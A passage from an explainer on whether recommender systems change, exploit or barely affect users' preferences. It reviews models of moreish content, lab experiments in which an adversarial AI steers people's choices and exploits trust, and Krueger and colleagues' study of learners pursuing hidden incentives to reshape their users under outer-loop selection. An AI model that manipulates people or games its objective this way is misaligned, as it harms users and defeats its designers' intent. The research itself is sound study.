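In the model, a user goes through a stream of items one at a time. Four numbers describe the stream and the user's alternatives:

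- $v$ is the average value of an item to the user's reflective side, while that side is still interested.
- $W$ is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants to continue. It determines how long reflective interest lasts.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, in which case the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality *moreishness*.

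A visit has two phases. In the first, the user's reflective side is still interested. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item is worth $v - W$ after subtracting the value of the time. The second phase begins when the reflective side has had enough. The user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse to continue, which takes a further $p/(1-p)$ items on average. These items are worth nothing to the reflective side, and each one still costs $W$. Adding the two phases together gives

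$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective side can't stop the impulse once a visit has begun, but it can foresee the impulse beforehand. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $v$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8, so reflective interest lasts five items on average. The platform then increases the moreishness of its content and changes nothing else.

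| Chance that impulse keeps the user going ($p$) | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | The user quits | 0 |

The user gets the same benefit from the first five items in every row. Moreishness only adds items the user would rather have skipped, and each takes one unit off the total.

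Moreishness also makes the user easier to predict. After each item, the user either stays or leaves. Always guessing "stays" is wrong only once per session, so it is right 80% of the time when sessions average five items and 90% when they average ten, even though the user's preferences are the same in both cases.

To the platform, the experiment looks like a success because engagement rises with every increase in $p$, until the user suddenly goes "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only $p$, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. This is because as long as the user gets any benefit from the visit, the platform can lengthen the session by raising $p$ slightly.

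A real platform has many users with different breaking points, so they would probably leave gradually rather than all at once. The model explains why some of those who leave might be the platform's heaviest users. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the ones who used the platform most.

### What session length can't show

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy. It can't observe how happy they are, so it uses session length as a guide. If people never acted on impulse, this would often be reasonable, because they would stay longer when they were getting more out of the platform.

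Suppose the platform runs an A/B test, showing different versions of the feed to two random groups of users, and the new version raises the average session from five items to ten. The content may have become more satisfying, with $q$ rising from 0.8 to 0.9, in which case utility has doubled from 5 to 10 (with $v$ still at 2). Or the content may have become more compulsive, with $p$ rising from 0 to 5/6, in which case utility has fallen from 5 to 0. The platform can't tell which happened from session length alone, and neither could a charity that wrote a browser plug-in to improve people's feeds.

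More detailed records of session length wouldn't necessarily help. The formula for session length gives the same answer if one swaps $p$ and $q$, because it can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. Suppose one feed has a $q$ of 0.8 and a $p$ of 0.5, another has a $q$ of 0.5 and a $p$ of 0.8, and $v$ is 4 for both. Sessions on both feeds average six items, but users' expected utility is 14 on the first feed and only 2 on the second, because users of the second feed stay mostly on impulse.

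Platforms could tell the two feeds apart by surveying users after a session and checking whether satisfaction rises or falls with its length, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. A very long session usually means that the user stayed interested if $q$ is larger than $p$, and that the user got stuck if $p$ is larger. By the model's formulas, people who have just viewed 20 items on the first feed have an average utility of about 53, compared with about −9 on the second. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they need only enough to find out which kind of feed they have.

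They could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the model, the gap between the intended and actual session lengths is $p/(1-p)$ items, so $p$ can be calculated directly from it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against aiming to minimise this gap alone, because a platform that nobody visits would also have no gap.

Engagement can diverge from utility even when users don't act on impulse. If $p$ is 0, $q$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 1.3, sessions last ten items and are worth 3, compared with five items worth 5 in the first row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The viewer reasonably keeps watching because they still haven't learnt, say, how to fix a tap. The paper proves that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish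 or holds the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item.

### When engagement and utility rise together

Making a feed more moreish can leave people better off, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection, as with a good joke. Similarly, the host in the party example could safely refill a bowl of salad. Kleinberg and colleagues represent this by letting value rise with moreishness. Suppose $v$ is $2 + 0.8p$, with $q$ and $W$ as in the table. When $p$ is 0.5, the session has grown from five items to six, and utility from 5 to 6.

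As $p$ rises above 0.5, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls. At a $p$ of 0.8, the session lasts nine items and utility is down to 4.2. Just below 0.9, the session lasts almost 14 items, utility is zero and the user is about to quit. A platform that measured only session length would see improvement throughout and couldn't tell that utility had peaked at 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if $p$ is never above 0.1, $v$ is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed for the user lasts five items, the most engaging feed lowers the user's utility by at most 0.73, from about 5. So on the second view, whether engagement is a bad objective depends on the content the platform has to show.

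The same arithmetic applies to features such as autoplay and break reminders. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item with little value and little moreishness that leaves the user's appetite for content intact. The feed with a $p$ of 0.8 gives sessions of nine items and a utility of 1. If one item in ten becomes a reminder with no value and no moreishness, $p$ falls to 0.72 and the average value to 1.8, while $q$ rises to 0.82. The session shortens to about eight items, and utility rises to almost 1.9. On a feed that isn't moreish, the same reminders would mostly be a nuisance.

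This theoretical model leaves a lot out. Each item is an independent draw from the same pool, so the feed doesn't adapt to the user during a session. The model also assumes that the user's reflective side correctly predicts how much a visit will be worth, which may not be true of people who reinstall an app they deleted last month. Finally, one visit has no effect on the next. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that models of addiction do include such effects, because past consumption changes how much a person enjoys consuming or abstaining. Their own model is therefore a pure case of the second view, in which a feed can make someone worse off without changing their preferences.

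### Whose preferences count

The modellers also chose to treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, summarising research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, acknowledges that nobody can know for certain what someone truly wants, and uses "preferences" as shorthand for considered decisions. People can be wrong on reflection too. Someone may disapprove of their taste for silly videos out of snobbery, even though the videos are the best part of their day.

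*Recommended Selves* (2026) defends a similar standard on philosophical grounds. It argues that the behaviour recommenders learn from is poorly correlated with people's second-order desires, which are much like Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences. The paper draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that establishing people's preferences requires sources such as introspection and discussion, as well as observation of their choices. Clicks alone don't show whether someone feels guilty about a pleasure. One can accept this without deciding that reflective preferences should always take priority.

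### Steering the feed, and recommending against temptation

People who know that their impulses mislead the system could try to correct it by refusing tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how hard this would be. In its model, users decide reflectively whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay on it, and the algorithm infers from their choices what kind of users they are.

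Suppose a tempting item holds someone's attention for ten minutes and a more rewarding one holds it for four. An algorithm that counts minutes will show the tempting item unless the person opens it less than 40% of the time. Refusing it means giving up something they still value, and the recommendations improve only later. Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon. People who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards what they want, but the algorithm in effect steers everyone else.

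The critical horizon can be long, but a signal that takes users even a little extra effort can shorten it considerably. Shirali's example is an extra click on a button that does nothing for the user except show that they aren't interested. X's "not interested" button is similar. The proof assumes idealised users and an algorithm that infers their strategies correctly, so it doesn't show how many real people would bother to press the button.

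*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) proposes a recommender that takes people's susceptibility to temptation into account. Each item has two scores, *enrichment* for what the person gets out of it and *temptation* for its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted average of the two, and they can always do something else instead of using the platform. In the following invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6.

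| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score that decides the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the platform | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Sitcom on the platform | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If the person would otherwise scroll on another app, recommending only the documentary backfires, because they will scroll, which gives an enrichment of 1, instead of watching the sitcom, which gives 5. Recommending both is no better than recommending the sitcom alone, because the person will choose the sitcom over the documentary. If the alternative is studying, it is best to recommend nothing, because even the documentary would draw the person away from something more worthwhile. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and then watched it on a 15-hour flight.

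Real platforms would have to infer both scores. Anwar and colleagues do this by assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. Their recommender did better than recommenders that ignored temptation, in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. These tests support the method only as far as one accepts the assumption about ratings, because MovieLens has no independent record of whether a film benefited the people who watched it.

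Some evidence suggests that people choose differently in the moment than they do in advance. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, in which Milkman and colleagues found a difference between the films people added to their queues and the order in which they watched them.

### Steering people in the laboratory

Researchers can directly test whether software can find and use people's habits. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in three simple games, using two pieces of software. The *learner model* was a neural network trained to predict people's next choice from records of ordinary play. The *adversary* used reinforcement learning to find ways of steering those choices. Training the adversary on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained it on the learner model and then tested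 it on real participants, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In the first game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. They saw a smiley face if they had won a cent and a sad face if they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, with the aim of making people prefer one square, the target. The rules required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply make the target pay more often.

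The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, though equal rewards might lead one to expect 50%. The adversary relied mostly on timing. It often began with a run of rewards on the target, and once people had settled there, it placed the other square's rewards on turns when they were unlikely to choose it. It also exploited people who tried the other square once, found nothing and went straight back, by placing a reward there just after they left.

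The second game tested self-control. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, which appeared in 90% of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes and received no information about how each person was doing. The 139 participants who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people were more likely to slip, but spread them out enough to keep people from becoming alert.

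In the third game, participants received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with a trustee. The investment tripled, and the trustee decided how much to pay back. The adversary played the trustee. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another version, trained to make the two sides' earnings equal, used the same patterns in people's behavior to narrow the gap.

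These results fit the second view well in one respect, because the learner model came from records of ordinary play, so the tendencies that the adversary used were already there. Those tendencies also seem to be specific to people. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary trained for humans against a standard learning algorithm in the first game, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time. An adversary designed for the algorithm got the model of human players to choose the target only 58% of the time. If both adversaries had relied on a weakness that any learner would have, each should have worked better against the learner it wasn't designed for.

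However, the adversary was a long-horizon system. It gave away rewards early to collect more target choices later, and over the course of the game it changed what people believed about the squares. A system can therefore exploit a habit and change a person at the same time. How people learned from rewards stayed the same, and the adversary used it to teach them something misleading.

People also differ in how easily they can be steered. George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the first two kinds of game in *Attractor Inversion*, using much smaller networks whose workings they could inspect. They found that a person's tendencies beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who resisted were close to indifferent between the options at the start. This roughly fits the second view, since an adversary has less to exploit when someone has no strong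 leaning. George and colleagues propose auditing platforms the same way, by fitting a small model to each user's records and flagging unusual drift. On a real platform, that drift could also come from a new job or an election.

A feed differs from these games in ways that make people both harder and easier to steer. Participants earned 40 cents plus small winnings, so they had little reason to think hard about a choice between two squares. They also had nothing else to do within the game, whereas someone bored by a feed can close it. The adversary had one target and determined which choices earned a reward, but a recommender has to use whatever posts exist and can't control whether a viewer finds them funny. However, a platform may have years of a person's behaviour to learn from, while the adversary had at most a few hundred choices. Dezfouli and colleagues measured behaviour only while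 the adversary was assigning rewards, so nobody knows whether the participants still preferred the target square the next day.

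## The view that the effect is small

Sceptics mostly accept Russell's logic, but doubt that today's feeds change people much, or that the systems behind the feeds would perform much better if they did. Some add that people were already looking for the content, and that becoming easier to predict often does no harm.

### Whether changing people pays

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zach Freitas-Groff agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people as Russell describes, but he was surprised by the claim that systems were already doing it. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be far smaller than both the noise and the gain from showing people what they already like.

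Changing one number in the earlier 100-item example shows why he might be right. Topic B won there because ten showings doubled the person's click rate, from 0.4 to 0.8. If ten showings raise it only to 0.45, the expected numbers of clicks are:

$$\text{A: } 100 \times 0.5 = 50 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 10 \times 0.4 + 90 \times 0.45 = 44.5$$

The person has still acquired some taste for B, but the long-term plan now loses 5.5 clicks. If $r$ is the later click rate, B breaks even when $10 \times 0.4 + 90r = 50$, which makes $r$ about 0.51. The person's liking for B has to grow by more than a quarter and exceed their liking for A. If it only matches their liking for A, at 0.5, B never makes up for the click it lost in the first ten showings, however many later showings the plan includes. On a real platform, A would be the best match the system could find among a huge number of posts, so it would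 be hard for B to overtake it.

Noise matters most just above the break-even point. If $r$ is 0.52, B gets 50.8 clicks, only 0.8 more than A. One person's total over 100 items has a standard deviation of about 5, so a system would need about 300 people on each topic before the expected gap was twice its standard error. That is a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

Real click rates are much lower than those in the example. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan attributes the low rates to people being "just not that predictable". Dividing every rate in the example by 100 raises the number of people needed on each topic to about 63,000.

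A large platform has enough users for that comparison, and Narayanan points out that recommendations can be accurate in aggregate even when they are poor guesses for individuals. But the platform would need a similar comparison for every sequence of topics it wanted to test. The break-even calculation is a stronger objection than noise, because noise makes profitable changes harder to find, while the calculation suggests that many changes wouldn't be profitable at all.

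According to Narayanan, Facebook once found in a test that sending people more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. So a platform's choices can change behaviour measurably, but this effect took a year to detect, and Narayanan says even six months is too long for most tests.

Ozzie Gooen, who replied to the post, thought large changes were plausible because people spend so much time on YouTube and keep getting recommendations from the same clusters of videos. He compared this to stories of people whose politics changed after years of watching cable news. Freitas-Groff answered that if changing someone takes that many videos, the clicks on the videos themselves should carry far more weight in the system than any effect on later behaviour. He added that he would find it "quite scary" to be wrong, because people would then be much more vulnerable to current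 algorithms than he had thought. Neither had measurements of how fast a feed can change people's tastes, which the calculation depends on.

They also disagreed about what counts as changing someone. Freitas-Groff wanted to exclude new information, as when a system introduces someone to a channel and they then watch its other videos. Gooen thought information and preferences were hard to separate, and asked which of the two a disagreement about abortion would involve. The platform gets the same clicks whether a person's information or preferences change. Freitas-Groff suggested an experiment that would give one group a recommender, then put that group and a control group in the same environment and see whether the first had become more predictable. He acknowledged that this wouldn't separate information from preferences. Showing both groups samples from the same channels before the final comparison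 would help to separate them.

### Content that gets clicks immediately

A commenter called reallyeli raised a different objection in the same thread. People click on extreme political content, which explains its spread more simply than Russell's account that showing it makes people more profitable later. A myopic system would show it for the clicks alone, so its spread is no evidence that the system gains by changing anyone.

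Evidence that users have become more extreme wouldn't settle the matter either, because reallyeli's explanation also allows for people becoming more radical through what they click on. The objection concerns only the system's incentive, so someone can accept it and still think feeds do a lot of harm.

The two explanations predict different choices when the post that would change the viewer is less likely to get a click now than another post the system could show. Reallyeli proposed giving an algorithm this choice, between an item with a high chance of a click and an item with a lower chance that polarises the people who click on it. A system that maximises only immediate clicks picks the first. If a system keeps picking the second, and stops when later clicks no longer count towards its score, that is good evidence for Russell's explanation.

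A platform could look for such choices in its records by comparing the predicted response to each post it showed with the predictions for the posts it passed over. It would have to rule out other reasons for showing a less clickable post. Narayanan explains that platforms deliberately vary their feeds and try out new topics to learn what people like. If a system kept showing a topic after it had enough data to predict that the person would rarely click on it, trying out the topic would not explain this, but an attempt to create a taste for it could.

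### Audiences that already existed

Some political scientists think people overstate the algorithm's influence. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, make the most careful case that people seek out what they already want. They argue that a far-right audience already existed but had little to watch in older media. YouTube made video cheap to produce and easy to find, so creators could supply what this audience wanted. They list reasons for the demand other than recommendations, including unemployment, social isolation and distrust of mainstream institutions.

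Researchers collected data on about 26,000 videos from 35 right-wing channels and divided the channels into three groups. The "alt-right" channels openly promoted white nationalism, the "alt-lite" ones focused on offending progressives, and the conservative ones were closer to mainstream politics. Views of all three groups rose between 2013 and 2016. From the middle of 2017, views of the alt-right and alt-lite channels fell steeply, even though these channels uploaded more videos, while views of the conservative channels kept growing or levelled off.

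YouTube started demoting far-right content only in January 2019, so that change can't explain the earlier fall in viewing of extreme channels. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had watched these channels because nothing closer to their own views was available, and left when more mainstream conservatives arrived. They call this a hypothesis that is consistent with the trends. It fits an audience with fairly stable tastes choosing from a growing range of channels, and is hard to reconcile with a feed that steadily pushes people towards the extremes.

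Manoel Horta Ribeiro replied to an earlier draft in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019). He had co-written a study of YouTube comments showing that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. He argued that an audience already waiting for white nationalist videos wouldn't explain this migration. He also noted that YouTube had banned the alt-right channels that ranked first, third and fifth by views, so the fall might partly reflect missing data and a move to other sites.

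The published version has a similar gap, because eight of the 54 channels that Munger and Phillips found in their original, broader list had no accessible videos. YouTube had suspended those channels or their creators had deleted them. The view counts are also totals as of May 2020, so older videos had longer to collect views. That could exaggerate a recent decline, although the conservative channels' view counts held up by the same measure.

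The migration from mild to extreme videos doesn't prove that people's tastes changed. Someone who always preferred extreme videos might start with the popular channels and find the extreme ones later. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know what people thought before they started watching. Horta Ribeiro concedes that his study didn't show that the algorithm had a noteworthy effect on the alt-right audience. He adds that this isn't evidence that there was no effect, since the study covered only a couple of months of recommendations in 2019 and didn't include personalised ones.

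Views are also an imperfect measure of demand. People may watch more than they want to, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows, so a large audience doesn't prove that its members are getting what they would choose on reflection. The demand-side account is a good answer to the claim that feeds create tastes, but a much weaker answer to the second view.

*The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) gives changes in people's tastes a larger role. Munger still rejects the idea that the algorithm leads people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos, and says no academic research has found anything like it. But he now describes radicalisation as feedback in which creators and audiences radicalise each other. Creators see which videos get views, likes and comments, and adapt what they make. If he is right, people's tastes aren't fixed, and an experiment that changes only the ranking of existing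 videos will miss part of the process.

### A loop with weak links

Sceptics can also accept that every part of the feedback loop exists and still expect its effect to be small. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) divides the loop into three links: what people engage with affects what the system shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The paper concludes that each link probably exists, but that the effects may be small and depend on the context.

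Weak links multiply into a very weak loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an election moves someone's clicks 10 points towards one party. The feed moves half as far as the clicks, the person's opinions move a fifth as far as the feed, and their clicks then move half as far as their opinions. Each trip round the loop passes on $g = 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ of the previous change, so the total is

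$$10\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1-g} \approx 10.5 \text{ points}$$

The loop has added only half a point. If every link passed on 90% of the change, $g$ would be about 0.73 and the total would be about 37 points. Even then the process would have a limit, and Stray and colleagues mention several things that could stop it sooner, including rules that keep a feed varied, the number of hours in a day, and the influence of friends and family.

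The last link, Russell's assumption that more extreme users are easier to serve, may even be backwards. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that strong partisans are more likely than moderates to engage with content from the other side. In one study, visitors to websites with white supremacist content were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the New York Times site in the same month. But those visitors may have picked the articles that suited them, or followed a link from someone mocking the newspaper.

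A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed moves 1% of its users by 20 points and has no effect on the rest, the average change is 0.2 points, which an ordinary experiment could easily miss. On a platform with 100 million users, that 1% is a million people. Small effects might also accumulate over years of exposure to the same themes. Stray and colleagues raise both possibilities and say both are hard to observe.

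Researchers have outlined a way to test the whole loop on a video platform, using the same three measures in each experiment: how often people watch at least two minutes of an extreme video when offered one, how extreme their recommended videos are, and how much sympathy for violent radicalisation they express in a survey. In the first experiment, a browser extension would engage with extreme videos in the background to see how the feed responded. The second would survey people before and after changing how extreme their feeds were. The third would check whether the people whose views had changed also changed what they watched. The researchers suggest running the experiments for perhaps six months. For ethical reasons, they might only be able to make feeds less extreme, and people who become more moderate under a less extreme feed might not become more radical under a more extreme one.

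### Predictability that people welcome

Suppose someone divides their listening equally among eight genres. Their choices have an entropy of 3 bits, and the best guess about the next song's genre is right 12.5% of the time. Then a streaming service plays them some Ethiopian jazz and they love it. Half their listening now goes to Ethiopian jazz, with the rest spread evenly over the original eight genres. Entropy falls to 2.5 bits and the best guess is right 50% of the time, but the listener is happy with the change.

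Recommenders are good at this kind of discovery. Narayanan gives the example of restaurants in Princeton, New Jersey, where he lives. The town is too small to support an account devoted to its food, but TikTok can pick out the few relevant videos from accounts that mostly post about other things. In a post about its research on feedback loops, Facebook (2021) similarly describes the ideal recommender as one that works out what people like and makes recommendations that improve their lives.

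The same post asks what happens when the system gives too much weight to behaviour that doesn't reflect people's true preferences, or when those preferences have drifted towards something harmful. Like the viewer whose feed filled up with football, a listener who had stopped hearing the other genres might produce the same figures as the jazz fan. Asking both listeners whether they were happy with what they had been hearing would help tell them apart.

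Predictability can also rise while recommendations get worse. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) models a platform that learns from users' behaviour without accounting for how its own recommendations influenced that behaviour. In the model, users behave more like one another and get less out of what they consume. They would also be easier to predict, because most recommenders base their predictions on what similar people did. The paper also recommends reporting how effects differ among users, since an average could combine gains for some with losses for others.

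### Where the three views disagree

The views can all be true at once, since a feed could transform a few people, exploit the habits of many others and barely affect the rest. But they differ on which of these outcomes researchers should find most often.

| Question | Feeds change people for engagement | Feeds exploit existing habits | The effect is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do deployed systems give up responses now to get more later? | Yes | They don't need to | Rarely, because it seldom pays |
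| Do people who have used a feed choose differently from the same options than similar people who haven't? | Yes | Not necessarily | Very little, on average |
| Does using a feed make people's choices easier to guess, with the options held fixed? | Yes | They were already predictable | Very little, or in ways they welcome |
| What happens when the feed stops? | New tastes last for a while | The behaviour fades without its trigger | People look for the same content elsewhere |
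| Does ranking by engagement show people more of what they would reject on reflection? | Yes, if they judge by their earlier tastes | Yes, even by their present tastes | Not much more than they would find for themselves |
| Do small averages hide large effects on some people, or effects that build up over years? | Probably | Possibly, for people with strong impulses | Mostly not |

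## Do deployed recommenders look far enough ahead to gain from changing people?

A myopic system gains nothing from changing people if the benefit comes later, so Russell's argument applies to a real platform only if the platform counts later responses in some way (at least fourteen of them, in the earlier example with topics A and B). The ranking software may do this, or the company may do it by testing many versions of a myopic ranker and keeping the one with the best results a month later.

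### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how selection from outside can defeat a myopic design. In their terms, an incentive is *present* when a behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given unlimited capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from one that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way, which it may not do because it lacks data or because another behaviour scores higher.

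Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, and some readers are hard to predict. The recommender could then improve its score by driving those readers away. A myopic algorithm gets no information about how its choices affect who comes back, so it doesn't learn to act on this incentive. But a change in the training method can lead it to do so, even if the site keeps scoring it the same way.

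Krueger and colleagues tested adding an *outer loop*, a second process that selects among learners. They mostly used population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner side by side. After every few steps, it compares their scores, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast they learn. Each learner still optimises only its current step.

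The first test is a prediction problem. At each step, the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, if it guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing just above 0.5 for the first number raises the expected error to about 2.25 at the first step, but lowers it to about 1.25 at every later step.

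The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and 1 less at the next step. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test because it is giving up reward now for reward later.

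Learners without an outer loop passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training they often failed, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. One reason is that selection works over a longer period than the learners do, so a learner that has acted to raise its later rewards scores higher when learners are compared. Another is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to have a higher score even if selection is based on a single step. This correlation alone sometimes caused failures in a simple Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. The system kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result.

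They also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices immediate reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next, so selection no longer favours the learner that made the sacrifice. With swapping, failures fell almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The worst exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

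### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which type of article a reader will click on and chooses the top article based on that prediction. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and readers who dislike it become less likely to. Showing a reader an article also always makes readers of that type more interested in that type of article.

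The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that selected the most accurate ones every 10 steps, and ran 20 trials. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically dominated the site. A site can therefore get better at predicting its readers partly because other types of readers leave, without any individual becoming more predictable.

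Recommenders with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate recommenders without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less change when it was below that. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

Context swapping failed here because the copies of the site developed different readerships, so the best recommendations for one copy could be wrong for another. Swapping mostly hampered learning when there was no outer loop, and did little to reduce the changes in readers when there was one.

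As in the earlier simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how people change. The result also depended on starting with an even mix of readers, and on that mix changing faster than individual readers' interests. Still, it shows that knowing a recommender is myopic isn't enough to rule out Russell's mechanism. One also has to know how the company chose it over the alternatives.

### A/B testing as an outer loop

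Large platforms regularly choose between versions of their recommenders. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video app Kuaishou rank items with a formula that combines predicted responses, and use automated searches to set its weights. A formula that appears to consider only immediate responses, such as X's weighted sum, could therefore have weights chosen for their effect on whether people return weeks later.

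YouTube has published the clearest account of an outer loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of optimisation at the company. At the lower level, a ranking model trains on a reward that engineers designed. At the upper level, the company searches for the design whose trained model does best on its main business metrics, which it can measure only after days or weeks of live testing.

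Language models now do much of this search. One agent proposes changes and scores them on past data, while another picks candidates for live tests and stops the unpromising ones. They run roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten in the manual process. People provide the initial research idea and review the results. The agents can also rewrite the reward, drawing on about a hundred signals that include watch time, survey answers and retention (whether users keep coming back).

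Other companies are building similar systems. *AgentX* (2026) describes one already in production that generates recommendation experiments, runs them and learns from the results. *RecHarness* (2026) warns that letting a language model freely choose what to try leads to many costly, noisy trials and a low success rate.

We can only infer that A/B testing rewards a recommender for changing people, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. The main reason to think so is that a version under test normally keeps the same users throughout. If it gives them a habit in the first week that raises their viewing in the fourth, the extra viewing counts in that version's favor, which context swapping is designed to prevent.

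But population-based training selects more strongly than most A/B testing. It copies everything the best learners have learned, many times in one training run, whereas a company usually compares a few designs and trains each one separately. The effects that companies select on are also tiny. Two changes that the YouTube agents made to the reward each raised the company-wide metric by 0.05%. A design that raised the metric by changing people's tastes would have to compete with many that raised it by picking slightly better videos. The metric changes that Wang and colleagues report don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

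### How far ahead the rankers look

Some ranking models now count later responses directly, over horizons as short as about ten items. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta switched from scoring videos one at a time to scoring whole lists on Instagram Reels and Facebook Video. The new model predicts the response to each video given the ones before it in the list, and multiplies each video's value by the chance that the viewer is still watching when it comes up.

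Suppose a system can start a list with a video worth 1.0, after which 80% of viewers continue, or one worth 0.9, after which 95% continue. If the next video is worth 1.0, the first list is worth 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.8 and the second is worth 0.9 + 0.95 × 1.0 = 1.85, so the system shows the less valuable video first. Ranking videos this way increased time spent by 1.14% on Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video.

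A ten-item horizon is too short for topic B to overtake topic A, but long enough to reward keeping people watching. The formula doesn't distinguish a video that leaves viewers interested from one that is merely moreish in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, because viewers are likely to continue after either. Meta's system therefore fits the second view better than Russell's.

YouTube's rankers look further ahead. In 2019 the company reported using reinforcement learning to nominate videos, but as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a separate model then scored the pooled nominations. The system that Wu and colleagues describe does the ranking itself. YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, and later on the home page and Shorts. It orders videos by

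$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times R_{\text{lift}}$$

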